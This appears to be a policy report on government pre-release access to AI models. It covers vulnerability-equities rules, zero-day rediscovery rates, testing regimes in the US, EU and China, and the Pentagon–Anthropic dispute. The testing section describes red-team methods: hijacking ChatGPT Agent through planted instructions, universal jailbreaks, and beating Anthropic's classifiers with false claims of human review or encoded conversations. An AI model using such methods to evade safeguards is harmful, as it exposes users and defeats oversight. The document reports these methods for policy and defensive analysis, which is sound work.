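All three cases concern land use, so they apply to AI models only by analogy. The United States has no general licence for releasing a model, and the June order makes early access voluntary. The test also covers only demands that would be a taking if the government imposed them directly. A demand for a copy of a model's weights might qualify, because courts treat trade secrets as property, but a demand to query the model for a few weeks might not.

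Two Supreme Court cases about selling products are somewhat closer. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court held that the government could require a pesticide maker to hand over safety data, including trade secrets, before selling its product, as long as the company knew in advance how officials might use the data. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it held that the government could not make raisin growers give up part of their crop in exchange for the right to sell the rest. The Court distinguished the pesticide case partly because the data there concerned the product's dangers.

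Access for testing looks more like the pesticide data. If the worry is that a new model will help criminals break into computers, letting officials test whether it can is clearly connected to that harm. The access could include a version without safeguards, since criminals may remove them. Proportionality would limit how much officials could ask for. A few weeks of supervised testing would be easy to defend, but a permanent copy of the weights would not be if the testers could do the same work on the developer's servers.

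Access for intelligence work looks more like the raisins. An agency that wants to use a model against foreign networks would want it just as much if the developer never released it to the public. The release doesn't create the need, so it can't justify the condition, however valuable the intelligence might be. The government's best reply is that a release gives foreign hackers a new tool, and that its agencies need time to adapt. That would support a short head start for defending American networks, but is a weaker argument for using the model to attack other countries' networks.

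## Government first access to software vulnerabilities, 2010 to 2025

Intelligence agencies had early access to valuable and dangerous software flaws long before AI developers offered them models. These flaws, called zero-day vulnerabilities, are security flaws that the software's maker hasn't fixed, often because the maker doesn't know about them. Anyone who finds one can write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to break into a computer, and even people who install every update have no patch for it.

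The NSA can have good reasons both to have a software flaw fixed and to keep it secret, because its foreign targets use much the same operating systems, browsers and routers as American hospitals and army bases. Keeping the flaw secret leaves those hospitals and bases exposed to anyone else who finds it, but a patch would protect the targets too.

### The equities process

The US government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which "equities" are the agencies' competing interests in a flaw. The government set up the process in 2010 and kept it secret until 2014, when researchers found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that websites use for encryption. Bloomberg reported that the NSA had exploited Heartbleed for at least two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied this and, to support its denial, revealed that officials had a formal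 process that favoured disclosure. The office didn't mention that agencies had failed to follow the process for its first three years. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* reports that Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, said the NSA had been reviewing the flaws it found without taking them to the National Security Council.

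The Trump administration published a new charter in November 2017. It works as follows.

1. An agency that learns of a new flaw submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat has one business day to tell the other agencies. They have five business days to say whether the flaw matters to their work and whether they agree.
3. If they disagree, the case goes to a review board from ten departments and agencies: Defense (including the NSA), Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce, Energy, the CIA, the budget office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The board votes if it can't reach a consensus, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.
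4. If the decision is to disclose, the agency should tell the maker within seven business days. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board looks at it again a year later. It does so sooner if officials learn that criminals or foreign governments are exploiting the flaw.

The board considers defensive factors such as how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find or acquire the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. It weighs these against the flaw's value for intelligence, police work and military operations, and considers whether agencies could get the same result another way. It also considers the government's relations with companies and with foreign partners. The charter's default is disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw.

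The board can also choose something in between, such as warning only selected organisations or limiting how agencies use the flaw. No company or member of the public takes part. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, doubts that the board can measure the risk well, because even Microsoft struggles to tell which medical devices and banking machines contain a given piece of its code.

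A flaw can be exempt from the board's review if an agency buys it under a non-disclosure agreement or receives it from a foreign government under a similar arrangement. The agency must still report the exemption to the board's chair and tell the other members how many flaws it has excluded. A seller who wants to sell the same flaw to several customers has a reason to ask for such an agreement, so the exempt flaws may be the ones that other buyers are most likely to hold.

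This exception could matter for AI testing too. If a government tester uses an unreleased model to find a flaw in a browser, the flaw looks like the government's own discovery and should go to the board. But testing agreements usually have confidentiality terms, and an agency could argue that those terms cover whatever the model produced. The charter predates such testing and doesn't settle the question.

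### The count for fiscal 2023

For years, officials said only that they disclosed more than 90% of the flaws they reviewed. The first public count came in January 2025, when Senator Ron Wyden posted a one-page document from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Agencies disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year. Of these, 29 were new submissions and ten were flaws that the board had considered in earlier years and decided to keep secret.

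Outsiders can learn little from the number about the balance between disclosure and secrecy, because the document omits how many flaws the board kept secret. The 29 new disclosures could be 90% of the new flaws reviewed, in which case the board kept about three secret, or half, in which case it kept 29. The document also leaves out the flaws exempt from review, how long agencies had held the ten older flaws, and why the board changed its mind about them. The law requires the government to publish how many of the disclosed flaws the makers patched, but the intelligence agencies said they don't collect that information.

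Congress's intelligence committees receive a classified report on how many vulnerabilities were submitted to the process and how many were excluded. Wyden's office told Zero Day that outsiders still can't see how often the offensive agencies outvote the defensive ones. Only these reporting duties are set by law. The rest of the process is policy, so a president can change it.

The best outside estimate was that the NSA's stockpile probably held only dozens of flaws. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, based it on interviews, budgets and public documents and presented it at the Defcon hacking conference, according to Fortune's *When Government Secrets Keep You Safe* (2016). He had expected hundreds, and had "moderate confidence" in the lower figure.

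### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing. It let an attacker take over an unpatched machine across a network without the user clicking on anything. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years, and that officials had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep secret. If that timing is right, the NSA began using EternalBlue at a time when, by Daniel's account, no other agency was reviewing the NSA's decisions.

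A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then got hold of a collection of NSA tools. The NSA warned Microsoft, which issued a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later, and on 12 May someone released WannaCry, a program that used it to spread between computers, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. Europol counted more than 200,000 victims in about 150 countries. WannaCry disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 National Health Service trusts. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. In June 2017, Russian military hackers used the same exploit in NotPetya, an attack that the White House estimated cost $10 billion.

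The NSA isn't solely to blame, since the victims had had 59 days to install the patch. But many organisations take longer than that to update their computers, and they would have had five years if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw in 2012. The agency disclosed it only after losing control of it. The 2017 charter came out six months after WannaCry, and Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) presented it as a response to demands for openness that had grown since the leak.

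Theft is a separate risk from rediscovery, where someone else finds the same flaw independently. Even a flaw that no one else is likely to find for years can leak at any time. Using an exploit creates a further risk, because the target may notice and copy it. In 2019, the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group had used versions of NSA tools a year before the Shadow Brokers published their copies, and suggested that the group might have reconstructed the tools from an attack it observed.

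### How often others find the same flaw

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure rediscovery. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report for the research organisation RAND, used records of 207 exploits from a private company it called BUSBY. Some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products, so its collection may resemble an intelligence agency's. Before sharing the records, BUSBY removed another 20 to 30 exploits that it considered too sensitive.

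Ablon and Bogart checked which of the underlying flaws had become public by March 2016. They then split the 14 years of data into intervals and calculated the share of the company's secret flaws that other people had found and disclosed in each. The share was larger for longer intervals. The median was under 1% for 90 days and 5.76% for a year, and the share over the full 14 years was 40%.

The yearly rates behind the median also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points. Exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years after someone at the company found the flaw, but a quarter lasted less than 18 months. Newly found flaws seem to be at greater risk than ones that have already survived for years, and the median combines both.

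*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, used software makers' records of flaws reported to them. It examined 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android, and OpenSSL, the encryption software that had contained Heartbleed. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it. The overall rediscovery rate was 12.7%, but it varied widely between products.

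Their first version, published in July 2017, reported higher rediscovery rates. Less than a month later, *What You See Is What You Get* (Herr and Schneier 2017) acknowledged two mistakes. Some of the "duplicates" in Chrome's records were repeat reports from Google's automatic testing system or from the same person. The revised paper, published in October, counted only reports from different parties. It also dropped a thought experiment behind a claim in the first version's abstract that rediscovery of flaws the US government was keeping secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year.

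There are three main reasons why the two studies' rates differ:

- They looked at different kinds of flaws. People who report flaws for a reward often search the same popular products with the same automatic tools, so they often find the same things. BUSBY's researchers were looking for flaws that would support a working attack, and may have searched in less obvious places. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes, told Herr and colleagues that researchers rediscovered its most severe flaws 16.9% of the time and those one level down 28.1% of the time.
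- They counted different events. Ablon and Bogart counted a flaw when it became public. Herr and colleagues counted it when a second person reported it to the maker, which can happen while it is still secret.
- They watched for different lengths of time. Once a patch is out, nobody has much reason to report the flaw again, so Herr and colleagues could see rediscoveries only in the weeks or months before the patch. They thought their rates were probably too low for this reason.

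Neither study could measure how often a hostile government finds the same flaw and keeps it secret, which matters most. Ablon and Bogart could not get data on the flaws adversaries held, so they used public discoveries as a substitute and called this assumption weak. The only direct evidence on the NSA's stock comes from a tiny sample. Herr and colleagues noted that, of five serious flaws in the Shadow Brokers' leak, someone else had already found and used one, but they warned readers to treat this 20% rate sceptically.

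### Fifty flaws kept for a year

Suppose an agency keeps 50 flaws for a year. The table shows how many of them other people would find at each rate. It simplifies by treating the Harvard rates as yearly.

| Data | Flaws or exploits studied | Rediscovery rate | Expected finds out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUSBY (RAND) | 207 | 5.76% | 2.9 |
| Chrome | 1,798 | 10.8% | 5.4 |
| Firefox | 472 | 14.0% | 7.0 |
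| Android | 352 | 21.9% | 11.0 |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 3.5% | 1.8 |
| All four Harvard sources | 2,679 | 12.7% | 6.4 |

At the two headline rates, others would find about three or about six of the agency's 50 flaws within the year. The agency should also consider the chance that they find at least one. Even at RAND's low rate of 5.76% per flaw, that chance is about 95%, because the chance that all 50 stay secret is 0.9424^50, or about 5%, if each flaw is found independently of the rest. The harm depends on which flaw is found, and one as powerful as EternalBlue could outweigh the other 49.

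### The case for keeping some flaws

Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator who published the 2017 charter, argued that agencies need some flaws to pursue "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (quoted in National Cryptologic Foundation, *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight*, 2017). Without undisclosed flaws, it is hard for agencies to watch a terrorist group or a foreign intelligence service that installs every patch.

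RAND's low rate supports this view. Ablon and Bogart suggested that others rarely find the same flaws either because each one is very hard to find or because software contains so many. An agency takes little risk by keeping a flaw that is very hard to find, and if there are very many, disclosing one gives the public little protection because an attacker can use another. An adversary would also keep its own stock whatever the United States disclosed, so disclosing everything would disarm only the United States.

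Disclosure can even do harm, because criminals can study a patch to learn what the flaw was and attack those who haven't installed it. An article in Lawfare argued that disclosing a flaw is a net loss if no patch follows, because the agencies lose a tool and nobody becomes safer. Some old products no longer get patches. Matt Tait and Dave Aitel, security consultants with backgrounds in intelligence, called it a "mindbogglingly terrible idea" to review every flaw individually and disclose them all after a short time, as some had proposed.

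These are good arguments for keeping secret a few hard-to-find flaws in products that few Americans use. They are much weaker for a flaw like EternalBlue, which affected most of the world's office computers. If flaws are abundant, that is also a reason to disclose them, because an agency that gives one up can find another.

### What faster discovery by AI does to the sum

The 2017 rates come from a time when finding a serious flaw took a skilled person. AI models have since become very good at it. In April 2026 alone, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in Microsoft's SharePoint, according to a ProPublica story that Techdirt republished. The makers and defenders who publish flaws expect the totals to jump. One forecast in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) was for 70,135 published flaws in 2026, up from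 48,171 in 2025. The flaws that AI finds are also more likely to let an attacker run code on a remote machine, according to Google research that Kovacs (2026) reported in SecurityWeek, and spies value those flaws most.

If other people search *k* times as fast, they do *k* years of searching at the old speed in one year. The share of flaws they find in a year then goes from *p* to 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For the same 50 flaws, this gives the following numbers.

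| Speed of others' searching | Found at RAND's rate | Found at the Harvard rate |
|---|---|---|
| As in the 2017 studies | 3 | 6 |
| Twice as fast | 6 | 12 |
| Five times as fast | 13 | 25 |
| Ten times as fast | 22 | 37 |

Nobody has measured the right value of *k* for the flaws that governments keep, and a rise in published flaws doesn't measure it. Many flaws found by AI are minor. Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 flaws in Firefox, but only three warranted an entry in the standard public catalogue, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"*. If there are enough flaws, people could also find many more without often finding the same ones.

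Overlap may increase, however. Herr and colleagues pointed out that a widely available search tool makes rediscovery more likely, because attackers can use it too. Two people who give the same model the same code are more likely to find the same flaw than two people working by hand. Open-weight models make such a tool available to anyone, and Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that a researcher has already found new flaws with one of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.

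If an agency uses a model to find a software flaw 30 days before the model's release, thousands of other people may be able to find the same flaw once the model is out. The flaw is then unlikely to stay secret for years, so the agency's realistic options are to report it before release or exploit it quickly. The model would help the agency replace lost flaws faster, so it would lose less by disclosing them. But *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) raises the possibility that software makers will repair flaws faster than agencies can stockpile them.

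In *After the Flood* (2026), Daniel and Healey, who had spent years explaining and criticising the equities process, concluded that the surge in new flaws requires changes to it. A board that votes on individual cases and gives agencies five business days to reply could probably handle the few dozen flaws a year that the 2023 count suggests, but not hundreds a month. The government has also started a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to coordinate repairs, though experts told Geller for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that its promises were overblown.

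### China's 48-hour rule

The American process covers flaws that the government finds, buys or receives from partners. China has gone further since 1 September 2021 by requiring companies that supply network products there to tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology about a flaw in their products within two days of learning of it. A patch often takes weeks, so the ministry will usually know about the flaw before customers are protected. The same regulations forbid researchers to give details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's maker.

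The ministry soon showed that it expected early notice even from companies that found flaws in software they hadn't made. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in free software that companies use worldwide, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the code. The ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly told it about the flaw.

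A government could want these reports purely for defence, for example to warn power stations, but in China an intelligence service that runs hacking operations can also get them. In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), written for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced the reports through Chinese official documents and websites. They found that the industry ministry shares them with the national computer emergency centre, whose partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. They did not trace any particular flaw from a company's report to an attack.

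In its *Digital Defense Report* (2022), Microsoft found that Chinese state groups had used more zero-days over the previous year, and judged that this "likely" reflected the first full year of China's reporting rule. The timing fits, but one of Microsoft's own examples, an attack on SolarWinds' Serv-U software, became public in July 2021, before the rule took effect. Chinese hackers were also already using zero-days on a large scale. In *To Patch or Not to Patch*, Kenway and Garcia (2021) described an attack through Microsoft's Exchange email servers that had reached hundreds of thousands of systems by June 2021. Better-funded hacking teams and domestic hacking contests could explain part of the rise.

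Together the two findings make it plausible that the rule supplies Chinese hackers with vulnerabilities, since the reports have a route to the security ministry and attacks increased after that route opened. Neither publication includes a case that would prove it, in which a company reported a flaw on a known date and a state group began exploiting it soon afterwards, before the patch, with no sign that the group had found it independently.

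The United States has no general rule like China's. American companies mostly choose whether to tell the government first, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December 2026. American agencies decide whether to disclose flaws under a written policy that favours disclosure by default, with a vote that includes civilian departments, but outsiders can't check the results. The Chinese rule gives officials many more flaws, but the software's maker also knows about each one and is supposed to fix it, so the state's advantage usually ends with the patch. An agency that uses an unreleased AI model to find flaws faces no such deadline, because the software's makers don't know the flaws exist.

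## Voluntary testing before release, 2023 to May 2026

Governments first asked to test unreleased AI models as a safety measure, and developers could refuse. Until June 2026, American officials who found a danger in a model could tell the developer, but no agency had a general power to delay its release.

### Promises, reports and memoranda

On 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised President Biden that they would test their models internally and externally before release. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), independent experts would do part of the testing, and the companies would share information about risks with governments, researchers and civil society. They didn't promise to give any government a model, and officials got no say over releases.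 The think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out that the promises that mentioned particular systems covered only models more powerful than the best then available.

Governments took on a testing role of their own that November, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. In the chair's closing statement, the UK government (2023) reported that a number of countries and the leading developers had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a separate statement on the testing session, is more cautious. In it, ten countries, the European Union and the main American developers recognised that governments had an "increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders evaluated new models. Neither statement explains what would happen to a model that did badly. China attended the summit, but *Safety Testing* doesn't list it among the session's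 participants. Britain also launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, which became AISI in 2025.

The United States had introduced a compulsory measure three days before the testing session. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) shows that Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, though he used it to collect information from industry and not to put government orders first. Developers of the largest models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, who held the weights, and how they protected them. They also had to report the results of their own red-team tests, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Until NIST wrote guidance for these tests, the reports had to cover four dangers:

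- help with biological weapons
- the discovery and exploitation of software flaws
- the use of software to influence real or virtual events
- a model's ability to copy itself

The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The government received reports about these models but did not get access to them.

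Another part of the order required the Secretary of Energy to develop tools for testing whether models could help with nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats. The Secretary was to do this "solely for the purposes of guarding against these threats". The second of the five tests is whether there is a limit on use of this kind, and the June 2026 order contains none as definite.

The Commerce Department began with a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as developing such models. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent reporting rule (Inside Government Contracts, *Every quarter on the quarter*, 2024). President Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025).

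Voluntary access outlasted the compulsory reports because it did not depend on the order Trump revoked. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. The memoranda set out how the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart and suggest safety improvements to the companies. NIST did not mention any duty for the companies to accept the suggestions or to delay a launch until testing had finished.

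### From safety institute to CAISI

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI. He complained that censorship and regulation had operated "under the guise of national security", but kept the testing. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he told CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers and to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

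Lutnick also gave CAISI work that had little to do with protecting the public from American models. It would assess foreign AI systems, follow international AI competition, and defend American companies against foreign regulation that it considered burdensome. It would coordinate with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to develop and run tests. The same office therefore measured how dangerous American models were and how far ahead they were of other countries' models. The same tests can serve both purposes, since a model's hacking skill affects how dangerous it is and how it compares with foreign models. But an agency with both jobs has reasons to want early access even to a model that it thinks is safe.

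### The May 2026 agreements

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allowed it to evaluate their models before and after release and do other research with the companies. NIST said the agreements were meant to drive "voluntary product improvements" and give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and international competition.

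Developers often supplied the versions with reduced safeguards described earlier. The provision for classified testing was a change from 2025, when Lutnick asked CAISI to lead *unclassified* evaluations. Evaluators from across the government could also take part, and they regularly gave feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convened. The announcement, which summarizes the agreements, includes no minimum time for testing, no duty to fix what testers find, and no restriction on what other agencies may do with a model during a test. The full agreements may contain such terms.

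By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The figure appears to include evaluations done after release, so outsiders can't tell from it how many models the government tested before the public could use them.

The companies described their side of the agreements differently. *What we know about US stress tests*, by Rozen and Godoy for Reuters, collects their statements. Google DeepMind said it would provide its "proprietary models" and data. OpenAI, which already had an agreement, was working with CAISI on GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of its latest model for defensive security work. xAI didn't respond. Microsoft promised shared datasets and ways of working but didn't specify any models. Its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* also focuses on developing better testing methods, and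 announces a similar research agreement with AISI. An "agreement" may therefore cover anything from access to a model without safeguards to a joint research project.

CAISI had also renegotiated the 2024 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI to match Lutnick's directions and the president's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that both partnerships were "ongoing" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). That put all five major American developers into voluntary testing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

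The day before the announcement, news outlets reported that the White House was considering an order requiring officials to clear new models before release. A company that feared such an order would have found voluntary testing attractive. But three agreements are unlikely to have been negotiated in one day, so those reports alone can't explain much. The companies also couldn't have signed to gain approval under an existing rule, because no such rule existed.

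Within a week the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. On 11 May, Rozen found an error message at its address, and the link later led to CAISI's home page. The department and the White House didn't immediately answer her questions. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* treated the removal as part of a fight over which agency should control AI testing. That is plausible, since some officials at the time wanted to move the work to the intelligence agencies, and a lobbyist complained that there was "no clarity" about the administration's plans, according to Lawfare's *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*. But nobody has produced evidence of who removed the page or why, and its removal didn't cancel the agreements.

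CAISI was in a weak position to defend its role because Congress had never given it a permanent legal basis and its director, Chris Fall, was new. Fall had replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher whom officials had pushed out after four days.

### What the testers found

The best evidence that government testing made models safer comes from three projects in 2025.

The first involved ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer and use websites for its user. CAISI got early access, which helped its team understand how the system worked, and then attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker, but it then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker takes over an AI agent by planting instructions in material the agent reads. The combined attack worked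 about half the time. It could have let someone control the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

This was a real improvement, but CAISI found the flaws after the public had the product. Early access had only prepared the team.

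In May 2025 AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse for ChatGPT Agent, released in July, and GPT-5, released in August. OpenAI gave AISI unfinished safeguards, its internal rules on biological misuse, and versions of its models with some guardrails removed. AISI could also read the reasoning of the internal models that monitor for dangerous requests, and could have individual protections switched off to test the rest. The teams met about once a week. When AISI found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the safeguard and AISI attacked it again.

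AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that get a model to answer many kinds of forbidden questions. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some described product settings that let dangerous material go in or out without alerting the monitoring system. OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, and retrained some filters. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to get past the full set of protections, and its attempts set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user for doing the same.

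The third project tested Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", filters that look for dangerous requests and answers. CAISI and AISI examined several versions before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and continued afterwards. They had access to models at every level of protection, from none to full, and to the filters' design. They could also see the filters' live scores, which let testers tell how close an attack had come to succeeding.

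The testers discovered that they could get past an early filter by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the request, and Anthropic patched the flaw. Another attack encoded harmful conversations so that the filters didn't recognise them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that the company responded by "fundamentally" restructuring its safeguards to deal with every attack of that type.

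### How far to trust these accounts

Most of the detail comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which published their accounts on the same day and had an interest in looking careful. The government bodies supported them in more general terms. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute received non-public tools and details of the safeguards, and NIST credited CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements". The testers also wanted the projects to look successful. Neither company published how often the same attacks succeeded before and after its changes, which would have been much stronger evidence.

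Still, the accounts are specific and include some embarrassing admissions. A company would gain little by inventing a flaw that let strangers take over its customers' accounts. It is less clear whether the developers would have found the problems without government help. OpenAI's biological safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing. Some of the failures AISI found might also never have mattered outside the test, because it had help that no criminal would have, including protection from account bans.

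The projects show a good reason for supplying models without safeguards, even though such models are also valuable to a hacking unit. Anthropic's testers developed attacks against an unprotected model first, then adapted them to stronger defences. They also used unprotected versions to measure what the model could do and how harmful an answer was. Both uses fit the stated purpose of the access.

No government test is known to have delayed or stopped a release before June 2026. OpenAI launched two products while AISI was still testing their safeguards, and neither company mentioned a postponement. CAISI's 40 evaluations included unreleased models, but the developers may have held those back for their own reasons or not launched them yet. Developers could have privately delayed a launch after a bad result, but from what is public, testing led to changes in safeguards and the companies still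 decided when to release.

### Legal powers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives officials powers that CAISI and AISI lack. They apply to general-purpose models that companies put on the European market, and the strictest duties are for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the main American threshold of 2023. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, so officials can know about a model before it reaches the market.

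Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline.

If this information isn't enough, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model. The office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and require access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. The request must state what access officials want and why.

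Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses access or ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026.

Developers can release a model without the AI Office's approval, and officials will normally evaluate it after people have started using it. If a model could help criminals attack hospitals, a recall several months later might be too late, and it would be useless for an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

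### Filing before release in China

China requires approval for many services. Article 17 of its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, requires providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. In practice this covers the main public chatbots. Companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China are exempt.

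China's "filing" process is more demanding than its name suggests. A company assesses its own model and sends the results, its test questions and its list of blocked keywords to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials then test the model before the national regulator makes a decision. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials asked the models large numbers of questions, many of them about politics and President Xi Jinping. An employee of one company told the newspaper that the company had failed the first time for unclear reasons and that the process took months. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed it.

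A technical standard from February 2024 (TC260-003) explains what companies should test. It lists 31 risks, including threats to "socialist core values", discrimination, and violations of privacy or copyright. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions. In a random sample of at least 1,000 of them, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, so a company can't pass by making its model avoid politics altogether.

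The 31 risks don't list hacking or biological weapons separately, so a model could pass and still be very good at breaking into computers. Of the systems compared here, China's has the strongest control over release, but it mainly checks content.

### Results on the five tests

| Test | US voluntary testing, to May 2026 | EU AI Act | Chinese filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the tester separate from operational users? | Partly: CAISI doesn't hack, but other agencies may join in | Yes: the AI Office enforces market rules | Mostly: the regulator polices content, but no published wall keeps security agencies out |
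| Is government use confined to testing? | No published limit | Yes: requests must state a purpose and ask only for what is necessary | No: officials must keep secrets, but can use what they learn |
| Are criteria and findings public? | Only in part | Criteria yes, findings not necessarily | Criteria mostly, official questions and reasons no |
| Can findings change a release? | Only if the developer agrees | Yes, but usually after launch | Yes, before launch |
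| Is any wait limited and tied to risk? | Yes: nobody had to wait | Yes: no wait before launch, and later restrictions depend on risk | No: the measures set no deadline for a decision |

The EU passes the first, second and fifth tests, passes the fourth only after a launch, and half passes the third. China clearly passes only the fourth, though it comes close on the first. The American agreements clearly pass only the fifth, and they pass it because officials couldn't make anyone wait. Their record on openness has since worsened. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

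The European approach may look better here than it will in use, because the table compares written powers with what testers actually did. AISI's months of close work with OpenAI depended on engineers who wanted to help, and a company worried about a fine may give officials only what the law requires. But a tester that relies on goodwill has no remedy when a developer stops cooperating. This happened to AISI in autumn 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it access, as eWeek reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

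## The Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic and access to Mythos, February to June 2026

The Pentagon dealt with Anthropic mainly as a customer. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, the company's main model, since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had access to Claude Gov, a version for national security work. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Much of the public information about the dispute that followed comes from Anthropic's lawsuits, especially the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

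### "All lawful uses"

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon already allowed many uses, including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking. They banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model, so it relied on the contract.

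In autumn 2025, during talks about a new Pentagon platform called GenAI.mil, officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include similar wording. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating for the Pentagon. He wrote that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough to run lethal weapons, given how serious a mistake could be. He offered to help the Pentagon switch if it wanted another supplier.

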